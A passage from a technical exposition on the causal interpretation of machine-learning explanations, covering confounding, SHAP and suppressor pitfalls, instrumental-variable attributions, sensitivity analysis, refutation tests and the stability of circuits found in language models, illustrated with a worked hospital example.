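Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that learn which directions in a layer carry a given variable and patch only those directions. If a patched state should represent a severe case with treatment, for example, they average the layer's natural values over real inputs with both properties. During training, they add a penalty that grows with the distance between the patched state and this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched values closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the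 intervention. On artificial data, a version restricted to the relevant directions reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. It also worked better when the researchers applied the learned directions to classes not used in training.

The penalty makes patched states more natural on average, but it does not specifically target the harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues say that hidden pathways may remain. It also requires knowing which variables the layer represents. The penalty cannot be applied to ordinary patching, which copies a recorded value and involves no training.

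For ordinary patching, choosing two very similar inputs should keep the patched state closer to natural ones, and it reduces interaction, but it also reveals less. When the two sentences in the name-identification task differ only by swapping the names, both contain a repeated name. Noising then ranks none of the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, in the top 26. One of them, head 5 in layer 5, ranks second when the corrupted sentence has three different names.

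## Does an effect on the prediction reveal an effect in the world?

Changing an input or an internal unit and rerunning the network shows how that change affects the prediction. A doctor usually wants to know what would change the outcome, here the patient's actual recovery time. An input's effects on the prediction and the outcome can have opposite signs, even if the network is as accurate as its inputs allow.

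Suppose actual recovery times follow the formula that the hospital's network has used so far, plus some noise:

Y = 10 − 2T + 6S + noise

This time nobody recorded severity, so the hospital trains a new network on treatment alone. Treated patients took 12.8 days to recover on average and untreated ones 11.2, so the most accurate network is

f = 11.2 + 1.6T

Switching T on raises the prediction by exactly 1.6 days. Nothing confounds that measurement, because T is the network's only input. But treatment shortens actual recovery by 2 days. Training has added part of severity's effect to the weight on treatment. In general, if the outcome is βT + γU + noise and U is a hidden cause, the learned weight on T is

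β + γ × Cov(T, U) / Var(T)

The fraction is the average increase in U per unit of T. At the hospital it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the weight is −2 + 6 × 0.6 = +1.6. More patients or a larger network would not remove the error.

The network forecasts well as long as doctors keep deciding whom to treat in the same way. If, to shorten stays, the hospital stopped treating patients, the network would predict 11.2 days for everyone, but the actual average would be 13.

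Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate a company that predicts which customers will renew a subscription in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. The company's data don't include how much each customer needs the product. SHAP correctly shows that the model predicts fewer renewals for customers with larger discounts and more for those who report more bugs. But in the simulation, discounts slightly increase renewals and reporting a bug has no effect. The model's predictions don't match these effects because salespeople offer discounts to customers who seem uninterested, and keen customers report more bugs. Double machine learning still estimates a large negative effect for discounts because it can only adjust for recorded causes.

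The gap is also large when there are no hidden causes. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP values with the true total effects of inputs on outcomes in eight kinds of simulated data. The correlation was between 0.34 and 0.64, and an input's plain correlation with the outcome matched the true effects at least as well in all eight. One reason is that a model may give little weight to a cause if a later step in the causal chain is also an input. Another is that the model can use consequences of the outcome as predictors.

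Their own method, FADO, is a network trained on simulated tables to predict each input's causal effect from the table alone. It reached correlations of 0.79 to 0.98. It did worse on data from a real marketing experiment, to which the researchers had added a noisy copy of the outcome as an extra column. FADO estimated that this column had an effect of 1.03 standard deviations, although changing it could not affect the outcome. When several causal models fit the data, FADO can only average over them, weighting each by how common it was in training.

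### Inputs that cancel noise

An input can also affect the prediction without being associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a network needs the patient's age to interpret the reading.

Suppose half of all patients are old and half are ill, independently of each other, and that old age and illness each raise blood pressure by 10 points.

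| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 120 | 130 |
| Old | 130 | 140 |

A reading of 130 could belong to a healthy old patient or an ill young one. With blood pressure P, and A = 1 for old patients, the formula

f = (P − 120)/10 − A

returns 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one. Age has a weight of −1, although old and young patients are ill equally often. An input like this is called a suppressor, because it removes irrelevant variation from another input.

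Attributions to suppressors are easy to misread. A healthy old patient has a prediction of 0, compared with an average of 0.5. Their blood pressure of 130 is exactly average, so marginal Shapley values attribute nothing to it and the whole difference of −0.5 to age, which someone might take to mean that old age protects against the disease. Conditional Shapley values attribute −0.25 to each, which is still misleading. Age's total effect on the prediction is zero, because growing old also raises the patient's blood pressure by 10 points, which cancels age's direct effect.

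According to Haufe and colleagues, gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and partial dependence plots can all assign importance to suppressors. They propose that a method should call an input important only if it is associated with the outcome. This rule is sensible for finding risk factors but too strict for describing a network, because entering the wrong ages would make the network's diagnoses wrong. The rule would also exclude both fair coins from the first section, although together they determine the result.

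### What do image explanations respond to?

In a well-known case, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class, so researchers took the result as evidence that the method could reveal what a network had learned. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

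They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 9,600 photographs in three versions. In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each class had the watermark, and in the third version no image had it. The table shows each network's AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the classes.

| Training images | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
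|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first network clearly relied on the watermark, since its accuracy fell sharply when the watermark no longer indicated the class. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, this network's attributions should emphasize the watermark much more than the other networks' do.

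Clark and colleagues ran five attribution methods on each test image with and without the watermark, and divided the average importance of the watermarked area by that of the whole image. The ratio was around 1 without a watermark and around 2 with one, whichever images the network had been trained on. Across the three kinds of network, the presence of a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training images were confounded or balanced explained only 2–3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

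The researchers then reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels, rather than bright ones, had high numbers. The networks were about as accurate as before, but for integrated gradients, gradient SHAP and one other method, the watermark now mostly lowered the importance given to the area it covered. For integrated gradients, this is probably because pixels with high numbers are further from a baseline of zero and so get more credit. In a second study, with photographs of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, again regardless of training.

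These results are strong evidence that attributions can highlight a watermark that the network never learned to use as a clue. They are weaker evidence that the attributions misdescribe the network's output, because the unfamiliar watermark did change the outputs of the network trained without watermarks. That network scored 0.898 on clean images but 0.847 when most of the dogs had a watermark. The ratio also ignores signs, so it can't show whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or "cat". A more direct test would compare the attributions with the change in each network's output when the watermark is removed.

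### Using an instrument to get around a hidden cause

An instrumental variable can sometimes reveal treatment's effect on recovery even when severity is hidden. The duty doctor from the section on unrecorded causes is one, because the rota is unrelated to severity. Suppose the two doctors share the rota equally and half of the cases are severe. The first doctor treats 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, or 60% overall. The second treats 70% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, or 40% overall.

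Both doctors see the same mix of patients, so their average recovery times differ only because of treatment:

First doctor: 10 − 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.5 = 11.8 days

Second doctor: 10 − 2 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.5 = 12.2 days

Raising the share of patients treated by 20 percentage points shortens the average by 0.4 days, so the effect of treatment is −0.4 / 0.2 = −2 days. The calculation doesn't use the patients' severity.

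A valid instrument has to meet three conditions:

1. Relevance: it is associated with the input under study.
2. Exogeneity: it is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome.
3. Exclusion: it affects the outcome only through that input.

Only relevance is easy to check. If the first doctor also gives better aftercare, which shortens every stay by 0.2 days, the difference between the doctors becomes −0.6 days and the estimate becomes −3 days. Dividing by the small difference in treatment makes the error five times as large.

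*Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls exclusion the most critical and usually the most controversial condition. In its example, letters encourage doctors to give patients a flu vaccine. Sending the letters at random makes them unrelated to patients' health, but they may also prompt other precautions, which would violate exclusion.

Data can sometimes show that an instrument is invalid. *Necessary and Probably Sufficient Test for Finding Valid Instrumental Variables* (2018) describes a test based on Pearl's work that can reject an instrument but is inconclusive if the instrument passes. *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018) proves that no test is possible for a continuous input in the most general case, though weak restrictions on the model make testing possible in principle. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant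 Effects Models* (2024) shows that a violation of exclusion alone can't be detected in linear models. Analysts therefore have to justify their instrument with outside knowledge, and they usually estimate how much a violation would change the result.

### Training a model without the confounder

Sun, Xia and Liu (2024), in *Data-faithful Feature Attribution*, use instruments to produce attributions that describe the outcome. They assume that the outcome has the form

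Y = g(X, C) + U

where X is the confounded input, C is the other inputs, and U is the hidden part. Ordinary training learns g(X, C) plus the average of U *among cases with that value of X*. They want a model that learns g(X, C) plus the overall average of U, which is a constant and so doesn't affect the attributions.

Training has two stages. A first network learns how X is distributed for each value of the instrument and of C. A second network f then learns to minimize

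[Y − average of f(X, C) over values of X drawn from the first network]²

averaged over the training records. It never sees the recorded value of X, which is associated with the hidden cause.

At the hospital, the first stage learns that the doctors treat 60% and 40% of patients. The second stage looks for outputs that match their average recovery times:

0.6 × f(1) + 0.4 × f(0) = 11.8

0.4 × f(1) + 0.6 × f(0) = 12.2

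The solution is f(1) = 11 and f(0) = 13, or f = 13 − 2T. For a treated patient, SHAP attributes −1 day to treatment in this model and +0.8 days in the ordinary network, 11.2 + 1.6T. Sun and colleagues call this combination IV-SHAP, and the version with integrated gradients IV-IG.

Their illustration of the problem is about income. Ability is a random number between 0 and 1, education is ability plus another such number, and income is education × working time + ability. For someone with an education of 1.5 and a working time of 1, the share that education really contributes is 0.375. A model with ordinary training gives it 0.625, because educated people also tend to be more able. (The paper prints 0.625 and 0.875 because of a mistake in one of the averages, but the excess of 0.25 is correct.)

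On two artificial datasets with valid instruments, both new methods had much smaller errors than ordinary SHAP and integrated gradients. The advantage depends on how strong the confounding is. With decision trees instead of neural networks, IV-SHAP did worse than SHAP when the hidden cause was weak, because the first stage adds its own errors.

The main test on real data estimated how education affects weekly earnings, using records of 758 people in the US labour market. Sun and colleagues hid two test scores, for IQ and job knowledge, and used the mother's years of education as the instrument. Their benchmark was the attributions of an ordinary model trained with both scores. For a one-year reduction in education, the relative error was 0.57 for SHAP and 0.18 for IV-SHAP. For five years it was 0.55 and 0.15, and integrated gradients improved by similar amounts.

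The benchmark is only another model's attribution, and two test scores are unlikely to capture every hidden cause of earnings. The instrument, the mother's education, also seems to violate exogeneity. In the same data, its correlation with IQ is 0.226, compared with 0.340 with the person's own education. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the instrument is not ideal.

As a rough calculation, take a linear model where IQ is the only hidden cause, and ignore the other inputs. The bias of ordinary regression is then proportional to the correlation between education and IQ, and the bias with the instrument is proportional to 0.226 / 0.340 = 0.66. The instrument would therefore help only if education and IQ had a correlation above 0.66, which is a demanding condition. The smaller error may instead come from a poorly fitted second stage that shrinks the attribution. If the ordinary model overstates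 the effect of education, as Sun and colleagues report, this shrinkage could also bring the attribution closer to the benchmark.

A second test used census data, with quarter of birth as the instrument for years of schooling. US pupils could leave school at 16, so those born early in the year, who started school at an older age, could leave with less schooling. The attribution to one year of education fell only from 0.0218 with SHAP to 0.0206 with IV-SHAP, and there was no benchmark to check either figure against. The instrument is also weak, since average schooling ranged only from 11.39 to 11.57 years across the quarters. If season of birth changed wages by 1% through something other than schooling, the estimated return to a year of schooling could be off by 0.01 / 0.18, or about 5.6 percentage points.

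### True to the model or true to the data?

Sun and colleagues say that they are using a model to explain the outcome, not explaining a particular model's output. An auditor needs an explanation of the output. The hospital's network predicts longer stays for treated patients, and someone should find that out if the hospital uses those predictions to allocate beds or treatment. An explanation that reported −2 days would be right about the treatment's effect but would hide the fact that the network predicts longer stays.

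Auditors still need to know about the data to judge what they find. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring network may give weight to sex either because it discriminates or because it uses sex to remove sex-related differences from another input. In the second case, sex is a suppressor, and removing its weight could make the predictions less fair. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounded inputs.

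Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked inputs by marginal values than when they used conditional values, because conditional values also give credit to inputs that the model ignores.

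Their second example used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional values identified more of the 40 than marginal values did. The model was a type of regression that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so marginal values could miss a gene that mattered. Conditional values spread the credit across the group, which is useful for choosing genes to test in the laboratory. But they are "true to the data" only in the sense that they reflect its associations. Sun and colleagues' stricter aim would require an instrument for each gene that shares a hidden cause with the response.

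Advice to applicants is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues use the loan example to argue for explanations that are true to the model, since the applicant wants the model's decision to change. But their experiment measured only predicted risk. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, object that some actions reverse a decision without improving the applicant's situation, so recommending them means helping applicants fool the model. Their method uses causal knowledge to recommend only actions that should improve the outcome itself.

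The model may also have to change. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) cites a result that three goals conflict unless all the causes can be measured: predicting accurately, encouraging real improvement and recovering the true causal mechanism. In the hospital example, the confounder-free model, 13 − 2T, gives the right advice about treatment but predicts 11 days for treated patients, who actually take 12.8 on average. The ordinary network predicts that average correctly, but its predictions would favour withholding the treatment. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) warns that when people act on a model's recommendations, the model becomes less accurate, its owner has to redesign it, and those recommendations may stop working.

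## How stable are these attributions, and how can they be tested?

Suppose an auditor has the hospital's log of 1,000 patients, which records treatments and predictions but not severity. Predictions are 1.6 days longer for treated patients. To check how reliable this estimate is, the auditor uses the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 1,000 patients from the log at random, allowing repeats, and recomputing the estimate each time. About 95% of the results lie between +1.3 and +1.9 days, but the true effect of treatment on the prediction is −2 days. With 100,000 patients, the range would shrink to between +1.57 and +1.63 days, making the auditor more certain of a wrong estimate.

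The bootstrap tests only one of the things that could have changed the estimate. The table lists five, with a test for each.

| What could have been different | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of cases | Recompute on resampled records | A bias that all the records share |
| The causal graph | Recompute under every graph that fits the data | Graphs that nobody considered |
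| The recorded confounders | Work out how strong an unrecorded one would have to be | Whether one exists |
| The input | Change it slightly and compare attributions | Errors that similar inputs share |
| The training run | Retrain from other random seeds | A bias in the training data |

### Resampled explanations

*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) uses the bootstrap to put intervals around attributions. It trains a second network, the explainer, to predict how much masking each input increases the first network's error. It repeats this with several explainers trained on resampled data. The median of their predictions is the attribution, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval.

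One test of the intervals used a network that distinguishes handwritten 8s from 3s. It compared the explainers' ranking of the most important pixels in 100 test images with the ranking found by masking the pixels. Pixels with wider intervals tended to have larger ranking errors, even with only five explainers, and the relationship was stronger with 100 explainers.

A wide interval is therefore a useful warning, but the test doesn't establish that a 90% interval contains the right value 90% of the time. The network being explained also stayed the same throughout, so the intervals don't measure how much its attributions would change after retraining.

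### Every graph the data allow

Total effects depend on the causal graph, and several graphs usually fit the same data. The hospital's table fits at least three.

| Link between severity and treatment | Treatment's total effect | Severity's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Severity affects treatment | −2 | +4.8 |
| Treatment affects severity | +1.6 | +6 |
| A hidden cause affects both | −2 | +6 |

Severity lengthens the prediction in every row, so an analyst can report that without knowing the graph. The sign of treatment's effect depends on the graph, so the analyst should report both answers. If treatment affects severity and a hidden cause affects both, the range is wider still, and the total effect could be anything from −3.2 to +2.8 days. This is because nobody knows how severe the untreated half of the patients would have become with treatment, or the treated half without it.

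Sani and colleagues resampled the data and counted how often a link reappeared. This shows whether the sample was large enough to find the link, but an algorithm with a wrong assumption can find the same wrong link every time.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

The auditor's estimate is the sum of the true effect and the bias from leaving out severity:

−2 + 6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −2 + 3.6 = +1.6

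The 3.6 days are called omitted-variable bias. If a hidden trait adds γ days to the prediction of everyone who has it, then

bias = γ × δ

where δ is the share of treated patients with the trait minus the share of untreated patients with it. A trait that affects only the prediction has a δ of zero, and one that affects only treatment has a γ of zero, so neither causes any bias.

An auditor who doesn't know about severity can still use the formula. The true effect is negative if the bias exceeds 1.6 days, so the auditor can ask which traits could cause that much bias.

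| Difference in the trait's frequency (δ) | Days it must add to reverse the sign (γ) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | More than 8 |
| 0.4 | More than 4 |
| 0.6 | More than 2.7 |
| 0.8 | More than 2 |

Someone who knows the hospital can then judge whether such a trait is plausible. Severity easily qualifies, with a δ of 0.6 and a γ of 6.

The same calculation applies to an estimate that already adjusts for severity. Suppose this estimate is −2 days for actual recovery time, but doctors may have withheld treatment from frail patients. If frailty adds 5 days to recovery, it would have to be 40 percentage points less common among treated patients than among untreated patients of the same severity to explain the whole estimate. The resulting bias of 2 days is 56% of the bias from severity. If doctors are confident that frailty adds at most 4 days and that its prevalence differs by at most 30 points, the bias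 is at most 1.2 days, and treatment shortens recovery by at least 0.8 days.

Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, describe another approach, the marginal sensitivity model, which limits only how strongly the hidden cause affects treatment. In the auditor's log, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1. Assume that each patient's true odds differ from this by at most a factor Λ. The worst case for the auditor's conclusion is that the treated patients with short predictions and the untreated patients with long ones were the least likely to end up in their groups, so they should get the largest weights. For Λ between 1 and 4, the lowest possible effect is then

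2.8 − 1.2 × Λ

This value is +1.6 when Λ = 1 (no hidden confounding), +0.4 when Λ = 2, and zero when Λ = 2.33. At Λ = 4 it is −2, the true effect. Λ = 4 matches the actual confounding in this example, because severity changes the odds by a factor of 4, to 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones.

Neither calculation can show whether a hidden confounder exists. They are unnecessary for attributing a network's output if the log contains every input, but they matter when the log is incomplete, the features are concepts, or the conclusion is about the real outcome.

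### Dividing the bias among recorded variables

ConfoundingSHAP starts from the opposite situation, in which the confounders are on record and the question is how much bias each one would cause if left out. For every set A of recorded variables, Brockschmidt and colleagues define

bias(A) = effect estimated with A as the adjustment set − effect estimated with all the variables

and use Shapley values to divide the bias of the unadjusted comparison among the variables. A variable's share is the average amount of bias it removes, over all orders in which an analyst could add the variables to the adjustment set.

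The two duty doctors from the previous section, one of whom treats more readily than the other, make a good example.

| Adjustment set | Estimated effect of treatment | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.6 | 3.6 |
| Duty doctor | +1.75 | 3.75 |
| Severity | −2 | 0 |
| Both | −2 | 0 |

Severity removes 3.6 days of bias if added first and 3.75 if added second, so its share is the average, 3.675. The doctor's share is −0.075 because adjusting for the doctor alone makes the bias slightly worse, since differences in treatment among patients of the same doctor depend more on severity. The two shares add up to 3.6 days.

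Ordinary attribution methods don't measure how much bias a variable causes. A variable can strongly predict who gets treated without causing any bias, as the doctor does. Severity causes a large bias but doesn't change the size of the treatment effect, since treatment lowers the prediction by 2 days in both mild and severe cases.

The number of adjustment sets doubles with each added variable, and each set needs new regressions. Brockschmidt and colleagues save time with TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions for a new table without further training. With 11 variables, using all the sets still took seven and a half hours, while an approximation from 128 sets took 27 minutes.

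The first test of the method used simulated data. With 17 variables, the five true confounders ranked as the top five across ten random seeds. The simulated variables were independent of one another, which makes the confounders easier to separate than in most real data. Accuracy was lower with 200 variables, even with more computation.

A test using data from a randomized HIV trial with 1,054 patients is more persuasive. When the researchers replaced the real treatments and outcomes with simulated ones that depended on five of the patients' characteristics, those five got the largest shares. All shares were close to zero with the original treatments, as they should be when treatment is randomly assigned. In a separate benchmark with real patient characteristics and simulated outcomes, removing the highest-ranked variables worsened effect estimates much more than removing random ones.

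In an observational study of 5,735 critically ill patients, the method assigned a large share to an acute illness score. This is plausible because sicker patients are more likely both to receive the procedure under study and to die, but the correct shares are unknown.

The shares are only as accurate as the effect estimate used to calculate them. *Confounding SHAP*, a worked example in the documentation of the software package shapiq, uses 200 simulated records. The raw difference is 1.287 and the estimated effect is 0.487, so the estimated bias is 0.80. The confounder is assigned 1.11, and the other three variables are each assigned between −0.21 and +0.11. But if the example uses the equations in the paper, as its printed records suggest, the true average effect is about 1. The actual bias would then be only about 0.3, and most of the 0.80 would come from the S-learner's tendency to shrink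 effects towards zero.

The method also assumes that the full set of recorded variables is the correct set to adjust for. If the hospital recorded the duty doctor but not severity, the reference effect would be +1.75, and the method would report a total bias of −0.15 days instead of 3.6. In the second hospital, where treatment makes people ill, it would attribute 3.6 days of confounding to severity although there is no confounding. Brockschmidt and colleagues assume that every variable was fixed before treatment, which is false in that hospital. They warn against reading the shares as proof that an adjustment set is sufficient.

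### Refutation tests

A refutation test applies a method to a case where the right answer is known. If the method gets it wrong, its other answers are suspect. Three such tests are common:

1. Placebo input: replace the treatment column with a randomly shuffled copy. The estimated effect should be about zero.
2. Random cause: add a column of random numbers to the adjustment set. The estimate should hardly change.
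3. Ignored input: apply the method to an input that the network is known not to use. The attribution should be zero.

For the third test, the hospital network's owner can set the weights that carry treatment to zero, leaving the formula 10 + 6S, and run the modified network on the same patients.

| Test | Correct result | Without adjusting for severity | Adjusting for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
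| Placebo input | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Random cause | No change | Stays at about +1.6 | Stays at about −2 |
| Ignored input | 0 | +3.6 | 0 |

The placebo and random-cause tests don't detect the missing confounder. Shuffling the treatments breaks their link with severity, which removes the bias the placebo test was meant to find. The random cause is also unrelated to severity, so adding it doesn't reveal the bias. These tests can expose programming mistakes and overfitted models, but an estimate with the wrong sign can pass both.

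The ignored input exposes the bias exactly, because treatment in this network is still associated with severity. An ignored input unrelated to everything else would be a much easier test to pass. Brockschmidt and colleagues added the patient's ID number to the study of critically ill patients, and its share was close to zero. That is reassuring, but its raw correlation would probably have been close to zero too.

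Another common check is to compare several estimators. In the Parkinson's data, six estimators gave very different results, which exposed the duplicated voice measures. Here, all six would give +1.6, because none of them would include severity.

### Small changes and new training runs

An attribution can change sharply even when the prediction hardly does. The function max(0, x) returns 0 at x = −0.01 and 0.01 at x = 0.01, but its gradient jumps from 0 to 1. Sarpong and Commey cite studies in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction. The gradient of max(0, x) is correct at both points, so a jump is not always a mistake. But an attribution that could change with a rounding error in the input is a poor way to explain a prediction about a patient.

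In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024), Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues measured this kind of stability for image networks. Their method weakens the outgoing connections of an internal unit, tests whether the score for a class changes significantly, and builds the explanation from the units whose weakening lowers the score.

They repeated the search 1,000 times on four networks, multiplying the connections by factors between about 0.01 and 0.5. Between 98% and 100% of the selected units appeared in every run. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. If a unit's contribution adds to the score, halving or removing it moves the score in the same direction, so a test that only checks for an effect should keep finding the same units. The runs also used the same trained networks, so they did not test whether the selection is stable across retraining.

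Ahmad and colleagues added noise to images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured how much each explanation changed. Their method's explanations changed less than those of the seven or eight methods they compared it with. One reason may be that they selected the units once per class, using other images, so noise in the test image couldn't affect the selection. However, an explanation that was identical for every image would get a perfect score on this measure. They also obscured the image regions that each method ranked highest and recorded the fall in the predicted probability. On ImageNet, all the methods did about equally well on this second test, so theirs was more stable there but not clearly more accurate.

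Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, also present their method, TRACER, as robust. It replaces input features with a baseline value, records how every layer responds, and merges neighbouring layers with very similar activations into one "causal node". They evaluated it on image and tabular data and report that it outperforms common explanation methods and helps compress networks. Neither result shows that the causal map is stable. The map depends on the chosen baseline and on a similarity threshold. For example, two layers with a similarity of 0.96 are merged at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.97. Similarity is also a measure of association, so the output can depend on a small difference between two layers that are almost identical.

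Retraining tests whether an attribution changes from one training run to another. At the hospital that treats every severe patient and no mild one, several formulas fit the data equally well, so two runs may give treatment effects of opposite sign, each correct for its own network. An analyst who finds such differences should treat the attribution as a fact about one network and draw no conclusion from it about patients. Attributions that agree across runs may still be wrong about patients. For example, every network trained without severity at the original hospital will learn that treatment adds 1.6 days.

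### Do circuits stay the same?

Researchers who study internal units often look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for a behaviour. To test one, they replace everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the result depends heavily on how the replacement is done.

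The original study of the name-identification circuit in GPT-2 small replaced the heads outside the circuit with average values and found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. A later study replaced individual connections instead of whole heads, at the same word positions, and got a median score well over 100%. Using values from another sentence instead of averages lowered the scores, as did making the replacement at every word position.

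Some of these differences arise because the replacements measure different effects. Suppose one unit in the hospital's network adds a constant 10 days to every prediction. Copying its value from another patient changes nothing, but setting it to zero shortens every prediction by 10 days. The unit accounts for most of the average prediction but none of the difference between patients.

Miller and colleagues found the same thing in a transformer compiled by Tracr, whose algorithm is known exactly. One connection carries only the positions of the letters. Because these are the same for every input, replacing them with values from another input changes nothing, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only when researchers replace its values with zeros. Three circuit-finding algorithms had appeared to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the "correct"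 circuit was defined using the same kind of replacement as the algorithms.

Even with a fixed procedure, the circuit can change with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran a popular circuit-finding method on 100 bootstrap samples for each of three tasks and three language models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56, which is equivalent to two circuits of 100 connections each having about 72 in common.

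Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones. The paraphrasing test omitted one of the tasks, however, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples.

Changing the method's settings made a larger difference. In one billion-parameter language model, the lowest overlap was 0.07, between circuits of nine and six connections that shared only one. This is weak evidence about good circuits, because both disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. A comparison on another task is more troubling because it shows that two very different circuits can match the full model about equally well. Those circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20%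 of prompts.

The instability arises partly because a connection's true effect varies between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With the faster approximations that most studies use, the standard deviation exceeded the mean. Averaging over 1,000 prompts would still reduce the error to a few per cent of the mean, so much of the instability may come from connections near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could have a stable core that their measure doesn't reveal.

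*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) later reduced the variation between samples by improving the approximation. The usual method moves the input in small steps from one sentence to the other, averages the output's gradient with respect to a connection's value over those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in that value. Suppose the gradient is 10 in the first half of the path and 1 in the second, but the value changes only in the second half, by 1. The usual score is 5.5, although the change raised the output by only 1. The new method multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step and adds the results, which gives 10 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Across four language models and three tasks, its circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as those from the usual method.

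A circuit can score very badly on one prompt but well on average, which Miller and colleagues had found worrying. This can happen because the score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so a small difference can produce an extreme score when the full model's effect is small. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, the circuit appears to be off by a factor of 11, though the gap is only 0.1. Wu and colleagues found that most extreme scores occur on prompts where the full model's effect is close to zero, and they consider this variation largely harmless.

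Better scoring didn't remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in a grammar task. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues may have seen less variation because they averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit, which can hide such groups. In one case, a patch based on one sentence's circuit was meant to make the model favour plural verbs, but it made the model favour singular verbs on another sentence.
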